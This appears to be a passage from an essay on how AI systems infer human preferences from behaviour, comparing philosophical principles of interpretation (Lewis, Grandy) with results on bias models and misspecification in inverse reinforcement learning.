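The perverse explanation in the second row works for any behaviour. Suppose a planner p acting on a reward function R produces some behaviour. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p acting on −R produces the same behaviour, because the two minus signs cancel.

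Watching Leo in other situations doesn't help to choose between the explanations, because the perfect planner with R and the perverse planner with −R would still do the same thing if someone offered him cocoa or moved the tea upstairs. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that any reward function fits any behaviour holds even if the interpreter already knows what he would do in every situation. Yet the choice of explanation can determine whether a system meant to help him should fetch the tea or hide it.

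### Why not prefer the simplest explanation?

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. By this measure, the perverse explanation, in which a planner always picks the worst option, is almost as simple as the sensible one, in which it picks the best. Adding just two minus signs to a program for the sensible explanation turns it into a program for the perverse one.

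Other degenerate explanations are even simpler. Suppose we had a complete list of what Leo would do in every situation. Running the planner in any explanation of the list would reproduce the list, so no explanation can be much shorter than the list. One explanation uses a line or two of code to turn the list into a planner that follows it whatever the rewards are, and sets every reward to zero. Another uses a few more lines to give Leo a reward of 1 for doing whatever the list says, and a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. Both are only slightly longer than the list, so they are about as short as any explanation can be.

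Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects him and when. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A list of purchases doesn't show how much of a price was due to bias. Armstrong and Mindermann support their conjecture with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which a single character stood for the sensible explanation.

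More evidence won't change the odds either. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the proof, points out that theories with identical predictions always keep the same relative probability. If a system initially assigns the sensible explanation of Leo 1,000 times the probability of the perverse one, that ratio will be the same after ten years of watching him, so its conclusion depends on its starting assumptions.

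### Would Lewis have been worried?

Lewis's constraints would exclude all three degenerate explanations. Fit requires people to do what serves their desires, so it excludes the Leo who always takes what he values least. It doesn't exclude a Leo whose only desire is to do exactly what he does, or one who cares about nothing, since every action is then as good as any other. Lewis needs humanity to exclude these two. A system that allows for systematic mistakes can't require strict fit, so it also needs an assumption about which mistakes people make.

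Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar view. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. The proof applies to people as much as to machines, so people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and the principle of humanity plausibly describes some of them.

Lewis accepted in 1974 that if no interpretation satisfied every constraint, several might be equally good compromises, and he suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about what someone believes or wants. His credo was that anyone who proved that they could would have proved only that "we have not yet found all the constraints."

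This is a good answer to someone who concludes that there is no fact about what Leo wants. Lewis thought the constraints define belief and desire. On that view, if we say that a man hates tea but would choose it in every possible situation, we are misdescribing a man who likes tea, so there is no further possibility to rule out. Similarly, putting a minus sign in front of everyone's height and calling the person with the lowest number the tallest would not produce a rival theory of height.

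The credo is less helpful when the rival explanations are both believable. Nora may prefer the café throughout and give in to temptation at the shop door, or her tastes may change on the way, so that she wants a doughnut more by the time she gets there. Lewis could say that there is no single right answer, as in the case of the thief, but a system still has to decide whether to suggest the back lane.

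The credo is also suspiciously hard to refute, since Lewis could answer any proof by promising another constraint. He requires the constraints to come from common sense, so he can't invent them as needed, but he gives no argument that common sense contains enough of them. His answer therefore defends the claim that there are facts about what people want. For anyone trying to discover those facts, it restates Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behaviour is not enough without further assumptions.

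### Is a bias model the principle of humanity in code?

The case that such systems apply the principle of humanity is strongest for systems like the one built by Evans and colleagues. That system can explain a person's walk to a closed noodle shop by a false belief that it is open, much as Grandy's interpreter explains Paul's remark about the martini. It also allows for temptation.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) ties errors even more closely to a person's situation. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might focus on not spilling it and forget to keep it away from a laptop. The robot learns what it can from these demonstrations, then points out the neglected feature and asks for more demonstrations. It assumes the person wants the same things in both sets, but gives each set its own rationality constants because she was attending to different things.

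However, Grandy's principle concerns desires as well as errors, and most of these systems include very little information about which desires to expect. If a saucer of mud had been on the menu, Evans and colleagues' system would have started with a taste for mud being as likely as a taste for noodles.

Designers can avoid this by choosing which possible wants the system considers, and in a narrow task that may be enough. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved the quality of routes by 16–24%. The designers had already limited it to things travellers plausibly care about. It is much harder to write such a list for everything a person might want.

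Many systems also use the same bias for everyone. If β is fixed, the system models a surgeon and a small child as equally careless. An interpreter following the principle of humanity would ask what each of them has seen and learned. Leaving this out can distort the desires ascribed to them. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route choice, warns that a learned reward function can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model omits. For example, if a driver avoids a bridge because she thinks it is closed, the system may infer that she dislikes bridges.

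Another objection is that bias models are only engineering choices. A designer who finds that hyperbolic discounting predicts badly can replace it, and nobody would think the word "want" had changed its meaning. This distinguishes bias models from Lewis's principle, which was supposed to help define words like "want", but not from Grandy's. Grandy argued from what helps us predict one another, and an interpreter can revise a method that predicts badly.

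Another difference is that Grandy's interpreter compares other people with herself, whereas a music service has no tastes of its own and gets its expectations from its designers and from data about people in general. This makes it closer to Henderson's principle of explicability, which requires only that the interpreter can explain the errors she ascribes.

Models such as Centaur don't meet even this looser standard. Since they don't separate people's values from their errors, they can predict a mistake without attributing it to the person or explaining it.

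Some of these systems do apply the principle of humanity, as a method and mostly to errors. The closest infer one person's beliefs, desires and weaknesses together, as Evans and colleagues' system does. Zhu and colleagues' model of forgetting is also close, since it explains a user's odd route by what that user can remember, though it treats the user's goal as given. Boltzmann rationality with a fixed β is much further away, because it allows for mistakes but gives no reason to expect any particular one.

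### What if a system expects the wrong errors?

A system that is wrong about someone's situation can infer the opposite of her real preferences. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies systems that are mistaken about which options a person had. If a shopper buys the product in flashy packaging because she couldn't properly assess the cheaper one, the system may learn that she values flashy packaging. A worse case would be a guest at a buffet who takes dry bread because nothing else is left. If the system assumes the buffet is full, it will conclude that dry bread is her favorite, even though it is the food she likes least.

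The wrong model of a person's errors can do similar damage, as Chan and colleagues found when their system assumed Boltzmann rationality. No model of people will be perfect, so the practical question is whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct conclusions about what they want.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small error in a system's model of a person can lead to a large error in the rewards it infers. Their proof covers any task in which actions vary continuously, such as steering, and any record of what someone did. In every such case, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose inferred rewards have a squared error more than half of the largest possible. The person in the proof is contrived, however, because she departs from the model at precisely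 the actions the system sees.

They also prove a more encouraging result under two conditions. One is that a single reward function fits the data best under the correct model of the person. The other, called strong log-concavity, means roughly that as an option's reward rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. In that case

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × divergence

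The divergence measures how far the system's model is from the person's real behaviour, averaged over the situations she gets into. The number c is larger when her choices depend more sharply on her rewards. If c is 0.5, a divergence of 0.1 limits the expected error to 0.4. The limit is proportional to the divergence, so reducing the divergence to 0.05 lowers the limit to 0.2.

Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gradually changed the system's model from a nearly perfect pilot to this imitation. As the model came closer to the players' behaviour, the system's estimate of the reward improved, with no sign that a small mismatch caused a large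 error.

That is good evidence for a narrow task. The only unknown part of the reward was the horizontal position of the landing pad. The system started with the correct assumption that the players were trying to land on one, which is a much stronger assumption about their desires than it could make about people in general.

### How a tiny mismatch can matter

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which false assumptions still let a system work out what would be best for a person. They find that if the system assumes the person chooses perfectly, no departure from that assumption is safe. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it can still work out what would be best if the person takes each action at least sometimes and the best one most often. Nora doesn't meet this condition at the shop door, where she reliably takes the doughnut although she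 values the café meal more. If the system must also rank all the inferior courses of action correctly, it can safely be wrong only about β.

None of the standard models is safe if the system uses the wrong discount rate (how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay) or is wrong about how actions lead to outcomes. In 2022, Skalse and Abate counted any difference in the best behaviour as a failure and left open whether a small mismatch would cause only a small error.

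*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a small error in a system's model of how a person chooses can cause a large error in the reward function it infers. The error in the reward function is measured from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the inferred and true functions rank every course of action in the same order. If the system assumes even a slightly wrong discount rate, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5, and two functions that far apart have almost nothing in common.

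For example, suppose a reward function gives someone a bonus of 90,000 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 100,000 for leaving at the next step. If she multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step of delay, the penalty is worth −90,000 to her as she enters. This cancels the bonus, so the room doesn't affect what she does. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no amount of data can reveal whether a reward function contains cancelling terms like these, even if the system's model of choice is correct.

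Suppose the system assumes a rate of 0.9 but the true rate is 0.899. The system may include the bonus and penalty in the rewards it infers, since it calculates that they make no difference. At the true rate, however, the penalty is worth only −89,900 on entry, so each visit brings a net gain of 100. If nothing else she values is worth more than 10, she would maximize the inferred rewards by walking in and out of the room all day. With a larger bonus and penalty, an even smaller mismatch would lead to the same absurd result.

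Nobody has desires like that, and an interpreter following the principle of humanity would never consider them. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible reward functions could prevent some of these failures, though designers would have to avoid excluding the person's real one. So a system's assumptions about desires make it a better example of the principle of humanity and can also protect it from its mistaken assumptions about people's errors.

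Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that one reward function fits best, which is usually false in practice. They also object to measuring error by the numerical difference between reward functions. Doubling all of someone's rewards changes the numbers a lot but doesn't change what is best for her. If the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs hardly changes the numbers but reverses what is best. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that violates log-concavity.

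These are reasons to doubt that the encouraging result applies widely. But Skalse and Abate's theorems show only what could go wrong, not how often a system that looks for ordinary desires would infer anything like the room.

### Can designers list every bias?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that a list of known biases depends on what psychologists have discovered so far. If the list leaves out an important bias, the system will attribute the resulting behaviour to something else. A system could try to learn the missing errors from behaviour, as Shah and colleagues' system did, but without a restriction on what counts as an error, it would face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

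Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *From Observation to Intervention* that even one simple bias can be impossible to detect by watching. They consider people who learn from experience but misperceive some of their results. Suppose Tom chooses between two lunch stalls that serve a good meal 40% and 60% of the time, and he remembers half of his bad meals as good. To him, the stalls seem to serve a good meal 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% and 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 80% of the time. He will behave just like an unbiased man whose stalls really are that good, if both men start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way.

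An observer who sees only where Tom eats can only guess whether he is biased, however long she watches. If she tried the food herself, she could find out that the stalls were worse than he seems to think. Under Grandy's principle, an interpreter looks for a familiar pattern among beliefs, desires *and the world*, and here the observer can't check the pattern without knowing what the world is like.

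A system can sometimes detect a bias by experiment. People with confirmation bias discount bad results more heavily the more confident they already are. Biechy and colleagues prove that if such a person starts out confident enough, a long enough run of deliberately bad results will distinguish him from an unbiased person, because only the unbiased person gives up. The test can fail for a fixed bias, and nobody yet knows whether confirmation bias can be detected without such a test. It also requires the system to make things go badly for the person it is trying to help, although they describe a gentler version that never overrides his choices.

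People who are still learning raise a similar problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if we assume only that someone's choices improve well enough over time, her behaviour generally reveals her favourite action in each situation but not how she ranks the others. To learn more, a system has to assume a model of her mistakes, such as Boltzmann rationality.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to replace the list of errors with a principle that generates it. This principle, resource rationality, is the one Zhu and colleagues applied to forgetting. It also covers acting from habit, for example, which saves the effort of planning. Psychologists can use it to suggest errors that nobody has listed, then test whether people make them. A system can use it to favour explanations that don't require the person to think too much, and to give more weight to decisions people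 made after long deliberation.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid the problem that simplicity couldn't solve. It does count against the perverse Leo, who would have to work out which drink he values most just to avoid it, which is hardly a sensible use of a limited mind. But it doesn't obviously count against a Leo whose only desire is to do exactly what he does, since he hardly needs to think at all. They describe a similar case, in which someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, and one could say that she values exactly that sequence of purchases and nothing else. To exclude this, a system needs some presumption about desires as well as a theory of limited thinking.

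Resource rationality is also closer to charity than to humanity, because an interpreter who relies on it tries to find people as rational as their limits allow. Resource rationality and humanity give the same reading of someone who forgets where she left her phone. They may give different readings of the students who saw card (d) break the rule and still insisted that they hadn't needed to look at it. An interpreter who relies on resource rationality has some reason to look for another account of what those students believed, because it is hard to see what effort they were saving. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity can accept that they made the mistake, because she knows that people make mistakes like it.
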